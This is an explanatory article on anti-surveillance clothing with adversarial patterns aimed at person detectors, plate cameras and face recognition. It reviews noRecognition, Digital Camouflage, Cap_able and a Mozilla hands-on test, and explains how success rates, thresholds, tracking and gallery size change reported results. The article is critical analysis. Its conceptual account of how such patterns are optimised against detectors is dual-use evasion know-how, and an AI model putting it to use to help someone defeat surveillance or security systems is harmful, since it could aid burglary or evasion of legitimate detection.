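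An automated search produces the noise. Software places a pattern on an image, runs a detector, and changes the pattern if the detector still finds what the pattern covers. Accounts differ on how the software changes the pattern. TechSpot describes a reinforcement learning model, which learns from the result of each attempt. In *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)*, Kymberlee Price, who sits on the board that reviews Black Hat talks, describes a genetic algorithm, the kind of evolutionary search that Harvey used on the Viola-Jones detector.

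The fullest description of the project's research is *DarkCogswell*, on the amateur-radio site hamradio.my. It describes two groups of computers. One uses gradient-based optimization with the same three kinds of loss term as the KU Leuven patch, and the other combines evolutionary search with reinforcement learning. If that is right, the shorter accounts each describe one part of the same system.

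Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning need only a detector's output, so they work even when the designer can't compute gradients, but they are much slower than following gradients. This helps explain the 31.7 million digital tests reported in Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). That figure reflects how long the computers searched, not how often a finished shirt works, since the search tries many patterns that fail.

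Most of the patterns are repeating tiles, as in AdvTexture, and the size of the tile is critical to whether the pattern works.

### Eleven models and two rates

Swearingen tests his patterns on eleven models, which hamradio.my lists by name. They cover all three stages of a face recognition system.

| Stage | Models |
|---|---|
| Finding the person | YOLOv8n, YOLOv5s, SSD with MobileNetV2, SSD with ResNet-34, and a version of YOLOv5 copied from a deployed camera |
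| Finding the face | InsightFace's detector, RetinaFace and two versions of MTCNN |
| Matching the face | ArcFace and FaceNet |

The copied model appears to be from Flock Safety, which supplies number-plate cameras to thousands of American communities. rawveg gives the filename as flock_yoloV5.tflite.

hamradio.my gives success rates for two of the eleven, both person detectors and both in digital simulation. With a pattern covering the whole garment, the camera's own YOLOv5 missed the person in 148 of 240 images, or 61.7 percent. The standard YOLOv5 missed the person in 90 percent. These rates are second-hand, and they deserve less weight than figures from a paper that describes its test in full.

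The project's test design is better than that of many academic studies. It subtracts the rate for a solid black garment of the same area, a control like Wu and colleagues' grey patch, and tests on people whose images were not used in the optimisation.

But 148 of 240 is a raw count, so it probably includes successes that a black garment would also have achieved, and hamradio.my does not give the black garment's rate on that model. Chance could move the figure by about 6 percentage points either way, or more if the 240 images show the same few people from several angles. The rate is also for a full-coverage garment. A T-shirt covers less of the body, and in the AdvTexture tests a T-shirt hid its wearer less often than a dress did.

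Press reports went much further. According to TechSpot, Swearingen said his system had produced patterns that could defeat all eleven models. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) concluded that the patterns can fool Flock cameras, Axon's police body cameras and devices running Clearview AI, a face search service. Swearingen made a narrower claim to Fast Company Middle East, saying he had beaten every model individually but was still looking for "that one pattern that works across many models at once."

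In an invented example, pattern A hides a person from one detector 90 percent of the time and from a second detector 10 percent of the time, and pattern B does the reverse. Together the patterns have beaten both detectors, but a shirt printed with either one usually fails against one of them. "Beaten" is also a loose word for a success rate of 61.7 percent, since the camera's detector still found the person in 92 of the 240 images.

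Price says the tests used the same model architectures as products from Clearview AI, Axon and the data-analysis company Palantir. Those products may have different weights, so the results may not carry over to them, though different weights made little difference to the Maryland team's digital patches. The evidence on Flock is stronger because Swearingen apparently had the camera's own file.

Clothing is also a poor tool against Clearview AI because a crop of the face leaves out most or all of a T-shirt. A patterned neck gaiter pulled over the mouth could affect the embedding, as the printed masks did, but hamradio.my reports no rates for the face models.

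### A Toyota at DEF CON

In the project's first public test, Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera, with help from Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars. TechSpot quotes him as saying, "We proved it was effective."

Success with the Yaris is weak evidence that a hoodie would work, because a car is an easier surface than a shirt. Its panels don't crease, it has no swinging arms, and it is large enough to show a pattern clearly at a distance. The pattern also has to make the detector miss a vehicle instead of a person, which is a different output.

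The test is hard to judge even as a test of car wraps. TechSpot and Jalopnik give neither the number of passes nor a result for the same car without the wrap. That comparison matters because these cameras make many mistakes on ordinary cars. Jalopnik reports that Roseville, California, found its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29 percent of the time. The wrap also leaves the number plate clear because, as Bitdefender points out, obscuring it is illegal. Software that finds plates without first finding the car could still record the Yaris.

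Price expected the Black Hat talk to end with a live demonstration in which printed fabric would make ten models fail. Her preview came out before the talk, so it shows only what was planned. hamradio.my warns that the strong results are digital, and lists folds in the fabric and distance from the camera as unsolved problems.

### What the backers paid for

Swearingen asked for $5,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. By 4 September, a day before the campaign closed, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103, according to rawveg. That is about $171 each.

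The range consists of a neck gaiter, a T-shirt, a sweatshirt, stickers and patches. In August Fast Company Middle East reported that there would be 50 of each, each with a pattern generated for a single person. That makes 250 items, so either Swearingen made more than planned or many backers pledged without ordering an item.

Individual patterns make the clothes harder to evaluate, because a rate measured on one pattern is weak evidence about another. Each buyer's shirt would need its own test. Swearingen also keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies can't train their models on them. This is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the best results and buyers from knowing how their own patterns compare.

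Selling the clothes also makes their patterns harder to keep secret, because a camera company can buy a few shirts. One shirt would reveal only one pattern, but retraining on some patterns can help against others, as it did for SAC, a network that locates patches.

### Simon Weckert's shirt

Simon Weckert, an artist in Berlin, made Digital Camouflage, a button-down shirt with blurry green and pink shapes. Jason Koebler (2026) tried it for the news site 404 Media and describes the test in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*. He stood in front of a camera connected to a large screen, and the software drew a green box around him labelled "PERSON". The box disappeared when he held the shirt up in front of him and came back when he took it away. He repeated the test and got the same result.

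An independent reporter saw the physical shirt work, which is evidence most sellers can't offer. But he held the shirt instead of wearing it, so it hung flat and faced the camera, much like the KU Leuven patch. Holding up a plain shirt of the same size would have shown how much of the effect came from the pattern.

In *Artist creates camouflage shirt that's specially designed to fool AI surveillance cameras*, Edwards (2026) says the pattern targets YOLO detectors and the shirt is "no invisibility cloak". Weckert made it in response to cameras that Berlin police had installed outside Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station. Koebler calls them the first police-run cameras in the city that recognise objects. A test on footage from those cameras, or on their software, would show whether the shirt works against them.

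### The brands and their evidence

The Guardian article *'Adversarial clothing'* (Hill, 2026) reported in July 2026 that designers expected privacy to become a fashion trend. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, told the newspaper that one celebrity wearing adversarial clothing to a high-profile event could make it popular. Vollebak does not currently make any, according to *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026). Hill also quoted experts who cautioned that the clothing's effect depends on the surveillance system and the conditions.

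Yaacov names Urban Privacy, a label in Leipzig, as one of the most prominent brands. Nicole Scheller founded it in 2017 from her graduation project. Its products include clothes with large prints and a phone pouch of conductive material that blocks the phone's signals. The pouch works in a well-understood way, but the effect of the prints depends on which model a camera uses.

The Italian brand Cap_able gives a more specific figure for its AI Camo T-shirt, first sold in July 2025. According to Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right*, the shirt reaches up to "75 percent orange confidence" from YOLO, meaning that the detector found an orange, the fruit, with a score of at most 0.75. The shirt may also make the detector miss the wearer, but the orange score doesn't measure that, because a detector can draw one box labelled "orange" around the shirt and another labelled "person" around the whole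 body. Like the KU Leuven teddy-bear patch, the pattern also relies on a class that not every detector has, in this case oranges.

Cap_able has also marketed its clothes as a defence against face recognition. NtechLab, which sells face recognition, replied that its technology works anyway, according to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. NtechLab has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the garments leave the face uncovered.

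Some shops claim much more. Adversarial Apparel says on its *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts* page that its patterns "disrupt facial recognition, body mapping, and AI object detection", and the page title includes the word "untraceable". These three kinds of software use different models, and the adversarial T-shirts in the academic studies targeted only person detectors.

An older approach tries to fill a system with false data. At an earlier DEF CON, the designer Kate Rose launched clothes printed with imitation number plates, one of which spells out the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, according to Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion*. A plate reader that mistakes the prints for real plates would record false entries. Other kinds of software can still detect the wearer.

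### A hands-on test by Mozilla

Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* comes closest to an independent comparison. The reviewer bought or borrowed products from AntiAI Clothing, Yelo Pomelo, Cap_able, Oogaly and RiotAssembly, along with glasses from Reflectacles, which interfere with the infrared light that some cameras use to map faces. The reviewer then walked past an Imou home security camera that sent a phone alert whenever it detected a human, first in ordinary clothes and then in each product.

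All four Yelo Pomelo products and every AntiAI garment got past the camera without an alert. The Reflectacles glasses did not, but they stopped the reviewer's iPhone from recognising its owner. The garments failed against a second program, which estimates body pose from a webcam, possibly because pose software looks for the head and limbs, which a shirt leaves partly in view.

This test is stronger evidence than the sellers' own claims because it used real garments on a moving person and a camera that the sellers had not chosen. But it was small, with one reviewer and one camera, and the review doesn't include the number of walks or a result for an ordinary shirt with a loud print. Alerts are also a rough measure because many home cameras limit how often they send them, so a second walk soon after the first might not trigger one, whatever the person was wearing. A simpler explanation for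 the phone result than an adversarial pattern is that Face ID relies on infrared light, which the glasses block or reflect.

Prices in the review ranged from $8 for a mask by AntiAI Clothing to $770 for Cap_able's most expensive garment. The results do not suggest that more expensive clothes protect better, since some of the cheaper brands passed the camera test. Vargas (2026) concludes in *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak* that for now the clothes work better as a privacy statement than as reliable protection.

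### Recordings, updates and searches by description

TechSpot explains that noRecognition acts on the software and does not stop the camera from recording. Even if the shirt works every time, an officer who watches the footage later will still see the wearer, and a newer detector run on the stored video might also find them. The wearer then has the same problem as someone who posted a cloaked photo, since the model can change after the image is recorded.

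The software on live cameras changes as well. CV Dazzle stopped working when security systems dropped the face detector it targeted. Harvey recalls that this detector was the only one in general use, which made it a single point of failure for the whole industry. Operators now choose among many models, so a pattern has to fool several at once, and the wearer can't know when a camera gets an update.

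A bold pattern also makes its wearer easy to describe. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that US police had used Flock's FreeForm search at least hundreds of times to look for people. An officer types a description, and the software returns matching footage, sometimes from many hundreds of cameras. The searches included "person on skateboard" and "person wearing orange vest and construction hat", and some mentioned the target's race. "Green and pink flowery shirt" would be more useful than most of these descriptions, and a one-off pattern identifies its wearer even better.

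How a patterned shirt would fare depends on how the search works. If the software stores only the people that a person detector has found, then a missed person doesn't appear in the results. If it indexes whole frames, hiding from the detector doesn't help, and the shirt becomes the search term. Partial success is of little use in either case. Suppose each camera misses the wearer 61.7 percent of the time, independently of the others. After ten cameras, the chance that at least one has found the wearer is

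$$1 - 0.617^{10} \approx 0.99$$

Real cameras run similar software, so when one misses someone, the others are more likely to as well, and the true figure would be lower. But an officer needs only one hit to learn what the person was wearing, and can then look through other footage by eye.

If thousands of people wore the same print, a search for it would return many people, but camera companies would have a stronger reason to retrain their models on it. Few people currently want to wear one. The reviewer in The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology* liked Cap_able's message but admitted to being in a minority.

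### The arguments over selling it

Designers defend the clothes mainly as a way for people to refuse surveillance they never agreed to. Swearingen started noRecognition after he felt uneasy about going to a protest where cameras might track him. He calls privacy a fundamental right and told TechCrunch that the patterns let people "opt out of being tracked." Weckert worries about automatic judgement. He told Koebler that the Berlin cameras can detect somebody lying on the ground, so homeless people could trigger a police response. Rachele Didero, Cap_able's founder, told the Mozilla reviewer that the brand concentrates on systems that collect biometric data in real time because they are the "most harmful for human rights."

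Errors and abuse by the operators strengthen this case. Jalopnik reports that police officers have used Flock cameras to stalk their wives, and that an audit in Los Angeles found that 32 percent of the cameras' stolen-car alerts were false. Bitdefender mentions drivers whom police stopped at gunpoint after a wrong plate match. These harms involve cars, so a shirt does not prevent them, but they explain why people distrust the systems.

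A second defence of the clothes is that they are a form of protest. Scheller told Euronews that such fashion can protect identity and raise awareness "because it is so eye-catching", a remark reprinted in The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*. Domus' *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems* (2026) also describes Cap_able's work as partly meant to draw attention to surveillance. This argument holds even if the patterns don't hide the wearer, and a loud print helps attract attention. But it is a weak reason to buy the clothes for protection, because someone trying to avoid tracking doesn't want attention.

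In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) worries that the products are mostly security theatre, which makes people feel safer without protecting them. He argues that nobody has reason to trust them without serious testing, and even a tested design may fail against the next version of the software. "I don't want people to mistakenly rely on this stuff," he writes. The danger is greatest for people like the protester Swearingen has in mind, who might trust the clothing and go somewhere they would otherwise have avoided. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made the same objection to photo cloaks.

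Schneier's demand for testing partly conflicts with Swearingen's wish to keep his best patterns secret. But an outside laboratory could film people in the patterned shirts and in plain ones, run the footage through several detectors, and publish the detection rates without the patterns. This would show how well the clothes work today, though it would not address Schneier's point about the next software update.

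Clothing that hides a protester from a person detector would hide a burglar equally well, and could keep an automatic alarm at an empty warehouse from going off. The burglar would still be on the recording, and witnesses would remember the patterned shirt, whereas a plain dark hoodie costs less and is harder to describe.

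## How success is counted and why the rates do not compare

The T-shirt by Xu and colleagues hid a moving wearer from YOLOv2 in 57 percent of filmed frames. The invisibility cloak sweatshirts by Wu and colleagues succeeded in about half of the photographs, the insulated coat for thermal cameras in about 80 percent of indoor images, and the outfit in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* in 96 percent of frames when the detector had no defence. These rates cannot be used to rank the garments, because the detectors differ and each team chose its own detection threshold, its own rule for counting a person as missed and its own set of images to include in the total. Those three choices can change a rate as much as a better pattern can.

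### Ten frames under two rules

Wu and colleagues count a success only if the detector draws no box for the person, and a partial success if the box covers less than half of the person. Zhang and colleagues count a success whenever no person box has an IoU above 0.5 with the person's true box. IoU also falls when a box is too large, so their rule can count a success even when the detector's box covers the whole person and a bicycle beside them.

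The table applies both rules to ten invented frames of one person in one garment. Each frame has a single box near the person. The table uses the thresholds from Zhang and colleagues (0.5) and Xu and colleagues (0.7).

| Frame | Box score | Share of person covered | IoU | Coverage rule, 0.5 | IoU rule, 0.5 | Coverage rule, 0.7 | IoU rule, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 95% | 0.88 | Found | Found | Found | Found |
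| 2 | 0.81 | 90% | 0.80 | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| 3 | 0.64 | 92% | 0.85 | Found | Found | Hidden | Hidden |
| 4 | 0.58 | 88% | 0.79 | Found | Found | Hidden | Hidden |
| 5 | 0.86 | 40% | 0.40 | Partial | Hidden | Partial | Hidden |
| 6 | 0.77 | 30% | 0.30 | Partial | Hidden | Partial | Hidden |
| 7 | 0.62 | 45% | 0.45 | Partial | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| 8 | 0.75 | 100% | 0.45 | Found | Hidden | Found | Hidden |
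| 9 | 0.20 | 90% | 0.82 | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| 10 | 0.10 | 85% | 0.78 | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Success rate | | | | 20% | 60% | 50% | 80% |

The same ten frames can give an attack success rate (ASR) from 20 to 80 percent, depending on how success is counted. At a threshold of 0.5, a guard would see a box on or around the wearer in eight frames, yet the IoU rule counts the attack as successful in six. Wei and colleagues, who compared six cameras, are stricter and count an attack as failed even if the box covers only half of the body.

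Teams also divide by different totals. Zhang and colleagues divide by all the test images, but Wei and colleagues leave out anyone the detector would have missed anyway:

$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{people found with the patch}}{\text{people found without it}}$$

Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 people in ordinary clothes. When all 100 wear a cloak, it finds 50 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The attack success rate (ASR) is 50 percent measured over all 100 people, since the detector misses 50 of them, but 37.5 percent measured over the 80, since the cloak hid 30 of them. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), which tested a pattern on a full-size Audi, uses the second method, counting only cars that the detector found in normal paint.

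### Thresholds for score and overlap

In their supplement, Xu and colleagues plot detection accuracy at thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80 (their default is 0.7), with separate curves for people in normal clothes and in the adversarial T-shirt. Lowering the threshold can only add boxes, so detection accuracy either stays level or rises. The shirt's 57 percent success rate would therefore probably be lower, and at best about the same, at the 0.5 threshold that Zhang and colleagues used.

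An operator sets a detector's confidence threshold by weighing missed people against false alarms, and the designer of a garment doesn't know what value the operator chose. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) uses 0.7 and by default tests a person standing indoors, facing the camera from 4 metres away. A camera over a car park might run at a lower threshold and film people from above.

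The overlap (IoU) limit also affects the success rate. *AdvSerial* reports digital tests of one set of patterns at several limits, and the table gives the success rates against YOLOv2 in percent.

| Pattern | IoU limit 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 14.3 | 17.0 | 42.3 | 98.9 |
| KU Leuven patch | 52.4 | 52.6 | 58.1 | 96.8 |
| AdvSerial | 89.7 | 89.7 | 91.8 | 99.4 |

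If a detection counts only when its box closely overlaps the person, the detector's ordinary imprecision is counted as success for the cloak. The KU Leuven patch leads a plain white control by 36 points at an overlap limit of 0.5 and by 16 points at 0.7. At 0.9 the white control scores higher, because detectors rarely place a box that precisely on anyone.

### When AP and the success rate disagree

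Average precision (AP) and ASR measure different things. Suppose a detector finds all ten people in a test, and a cloak makes it draw one false box per person that scores slightly higher than the correct one. Half the boxes are wrong all the way down the ranked list, so AP is 50 percent, but ASR is 0 because everyone is still detected. If a cloak instead pushes the scores of all ten correct boxes below the threshold, ASR is 100 percent, but AP also stays at 100 percent if there are no false boxes.

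One patch can lower a detector's average precision (AP) more than another yet hide fewer people. In Wei and colleagues' digital test, the T-SEA patch, which lowers AP by causing extra boxes, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 44.5 percent. Their own patch left AP 16.5 points higher but hid more people, with an ASR of 54.4 percent.

In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) photographed a Peugeot 307 before and after covering it in adversarial camouflage. With the car in its ordinary paint, the detector SSD had an average precision (AP) of 99.5 percent but missed the car in 14.1 percent of cases at a confidence threshold of 0.25. In nearly all of those cases, it had evidently drawn a box around the car but given it a score below the threshold.

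Wu and colleagues report both success rates and average precision (AP), but this may not be possible in small tests. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) gives only success rates for its physical test, on the grounds that AP is unreliable with so few images.

### From single frames to a whole video

A rate of 90 percent per frame sounds close to invisibility. One second of video often has 30 frames, and if each were an independent trial, the chance that the detector finds the wearer at least once would be

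$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$$

The wearer would need a rate of about 97.7 percent per frame for an even chance of getting through that second unseen.

Results from neighbouring frames are correlated because the frames show nearly the same pose, light and background. Misses come in runs, and so do detections when the wearer turns or folds their arms. In an extreme case, a cloak might hide its wearer throughout 90 percent of clips and fail throughout the rest. The success rate per frame would be 90 percent, and the chance of at least one detection in a clip would be 10 percent. If the cloak instead failed in a tenth of the frames in every clip, the success rate per frame would be the same, but every clip would contain a detection.

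Zhou and colleagues optimised a hat, shirt and trousers over whole walks. YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86.2 percent of frames and throughout 39.6 percent of the 3-second clips. If misses had been independent from frame to frame, YOLOv3 would have missed the wearer throughout only about 1 percent of clips, even if each clip had just 30 frames, so the misses were clustered. *AdvSerial* measures the longest unbroken run of misses. At a simulated junction, the median was about 11 frames and the maximum about 29, which is around one second at 30 frames per second.

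*Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (2025), which targets cameras that record changes in brightness, also reports a success rate per sequence, which few studies of clothing do.

Whether one detection matters depends on what the system does with it. Many systems pass detection boxes to a tracker, software that links them from frame to frame into a path. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) studies tracking in self-driving cars. With the settings it cites for 30 frames a second, a tracker starts a new path after 6 frames of steady detection and deletes it after 60 frames without a detection.

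These settings help someone who is cloaked on entering the scene, because a stray detection does not start a path. But six detections in a row do, and they take only a fifth of a second, so turning sideways could be enough to cause them. Someone the system is already tracking has a harder task, because the cloak must work for 60 frames in a row to end the path. If the cloak works on 90 percent of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of that is 0.2 percent. At 98 percent, it is 30 percent. Jia and colleagues concluded that an attack that only removes boxes needs a success rate above 98 percent to affect tracking.

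*AdvSerial* tested one pattern on four trackers. The table gives the share of tracking attacks that succeeded, in percent.

| Tracker | How it follows a person | No pattern | AdvSerial pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | Links detector boxes, including low-scoring ones | 8.5 | 89.5 |
| DeepSORT | Links detector boxes by movement and appearance | 7.7 | 56.7 |
| QDTrack | Compares the appearance of many regions between frames | 14.6 | 29.2 |
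| SiamRPN++ | Searches each frame for a stored image of the target | 4.6 | 6.2 |

The tracker SiamRPN++ doesn't use a person detector once it has a target, so a pattern that defeats person detectors barely affects it. Someone has to select the target first, so it is of limited use for spotting strangers but suits an officer following a known person.

### What the camera changes

The KU Leuven patch's success rate varied with the camera in Wei and colleagues' photographs, possibly partly because of the cameras' software. In their digital test on YOLOv5, the same patch succeeded on 19.7 percent of unprocessed images and on between 22.9 and 38.3 percent of images from four simulated camera processors.

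Compressing images can make a cloak more effective. One version of Wei and colleagues' patch, trained without the simulated camera, hid its holder in 70 percent of photographs. When the team tried JPEG compression as a defence, the rate on those photographs rose to 90.8 percent. Security systems usually compress their footage too, so a rate measured on a phone's original files may be too low or too high for the same scene on a recorder.

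Simulation can also rank systems in the wrong order. Jedi, a defence that removes patches, had the highest average precision of the nine systems tested against Zhang and colleagues' joint outfit in rendered images, but it ranked fifth by attack success rate on film. Zhang and colleagues attribute its good digital result to rendering that was not realistic enough.

### A camouflaged car outdoors

Di and colleagues' study compares simulation and reality most directly, though it concerns a vehicle. They optimised a pattern against YOLOv3 on a model of a different car, then adapted it to the panels of a Peugeot, enlarged it from a 1:24 design and printed it on matte film. They photographed the car 394 times, with and without the film, facing four directions, from two distances on the ground and from a rooftop. The table gives AP and the share of cars missed, in percent.

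| Detector | AP, ordinary paint | AP, camouflage | Missed, ordinary paint | Missed, camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 98.8 | 94.1 | 3.9 | 17.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 98.7 | 95.9 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| YOLO11 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| SSD | 99.5 | 98.5 | 14.1 | 12.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.4 | 92.0 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| RT-DETR (transformer) | 99.5 | 98.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

Average precision (AP) fell for every detector, but SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the camouflaged car less often than the ordinary one. Against Faster R-CNN, the camouflage was therefore a weak success by AP but a failure by miss rate.

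Di and colleagues had also tested the pattern in simulation and on a scale model. The next table shows how many percentage points the camouflage added to the share of cars missed.

| Setting | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | +30.7 | +34.0 | +50.2 |
| Scale model | −11.7 | +7.6 | +30.0 |
| Real car | +13.1 | +5.8 | +2.5 |

RT-DETR was the easiest of the three detectors to fool in simulation but the hardest to fool on the real car. The simulation therefore overstated the effect and got their order of vulnerability wrong. Di and colleagues describe the scale model as an intermediate stage, but YOLOv5 missed it less often with camouflage than without.

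The study's two sets of photographs were taken about a week apart, while the team made and fitted the film, so light and camera positions differed. These differences may have had a larger effect than the pattern. In 200 evening photographs, Faster R-CNN missed the camouflaged car 0.5 percent of the time and SSD never missed it, although both had missed the car in ordinary paint about 14 percent of the time by day. Di and colleagues suggest that dim light hides the pattern's fine detail, but they took no evening photographs of the car in ordinary paint. They also did not test a random pattern as a control. A design made for the Peugeot from the start might have worked better.

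Like the noRecognition Toyota, the Peugeot was an easier surface than clothing. But its windows, wheels and lights stayed uncovered and gave the detectors something to recognise, as the head and hands of someone in a patterned shirt do.

### What a fair test includes

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) describes five stages of testing: digital tests on one model, worn patterns at short range, changes of distance and camera, tracking over time, and combined visible and thermal cameras. Most papers cover only the early stages. The two success rates reported for noRecognition come from first-stage tests. The table lists what a test of clothing needs, with a case that shows why.

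| A fair test includes | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A control pattern of the same size | Plain grey caused more than half of the AP drop when Wu and colleagues tried their YOLOv2 patch on a Faster R-CNN model |
| Ordinary clothes, filmed at the same time | Detectors combining visible and thermal images missed 15 to 20 percent of people in ordinary clothes |
| Several wearers | Zhang and colleagues' patterns weakened when they shifted slightly on the body, as they would on people of different shapes |
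| All angles | The AdvSerial patterns for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 worked from most directions but almost never from a few angles behind the wearer |
| Several distances | The joint outfit's success against two of the nine defences dropped sharply beyond 6 metres |
| Normal movement | In the *AdvSerial* tests, AdvTexture clothing hid a standing person 92 percent of the time and a walking one 47 percent |
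| Several cameras | The KU Leuven patch worked in 35 percent of pictures from one camera and none from another |
| Current models the designer did not use | With a pattern made for YOLOv2, YOLOv8 found 64 percent of people and YOLOv12 found 92 percent |
| Tracking | The same pattern disrupted ByteTrack almost every time and SiamRPN++ hardly ever |

Such a test doesn't have to be very large. With three garments (adversarial, random and plain), five wearers and four distances, a team would need 60 recordings. Each wearer could walk and then turn in a circle while several cameras film side by side. The team could then run every new detector on the stored footage, which would also show how long a pattern keeps working.

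### Measuring protection from face recognition

For face recognition, the equivalent figure is the protection rate, which depends heavily on the size of the gallery. Suppose a cloak lowers the similarity between a new photo and the wearer's gallery photo so far that a random stranger has a chance q of scoring higher. If the gallery holds N strangers, with one photo each, the chance that at least one of them outranks the wearer is

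$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

The table uses an invented cloak for which q is 1 in 10,000. It assumes that strangers' scores are independent.

| Strangers in gallery | Average number ranked above the wearer | Right name not first | Right name not in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% | Almost 0% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | Almost 0% |
| 100,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | Almost 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

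The same cloak can have a protection rate of 10 percent or nearly 100 percent, depending on the gallery and how many candidates an investigator reviews. A rate measured against a few hundred people may understate protection in a national database, as long as the system only ranks faces. The LowKey tests showed that other photos of the wearer in the gallery reduce protection, because each one is another chance of a match.

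Automatic systems also apply a threshold, which the operator sets by choosing how many false matches to accept. If each comparison with a stranger has a chance f of passing the threshold, a search of N strangers has a chance of about N × f of producing a false match. To limit false matches to one search in a thousand, f must be 1 in a million for a gallery of 1,000 people and 1 in 12 billion for a gallery of 12 million. The larger gallery needs a stricter threshold, so a smaller fall in similarity is enough to avoid an automatic match.

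A stricter match threshold rejects more unaltered photos as well as more cloaked ones, so a protection rate should be reported with the rate for unaltered photos under the same setting. Testers should also report whether the system applied a threshold or only ranked the gallery, because this difference probably explains part of the disagreement over Fawkes.
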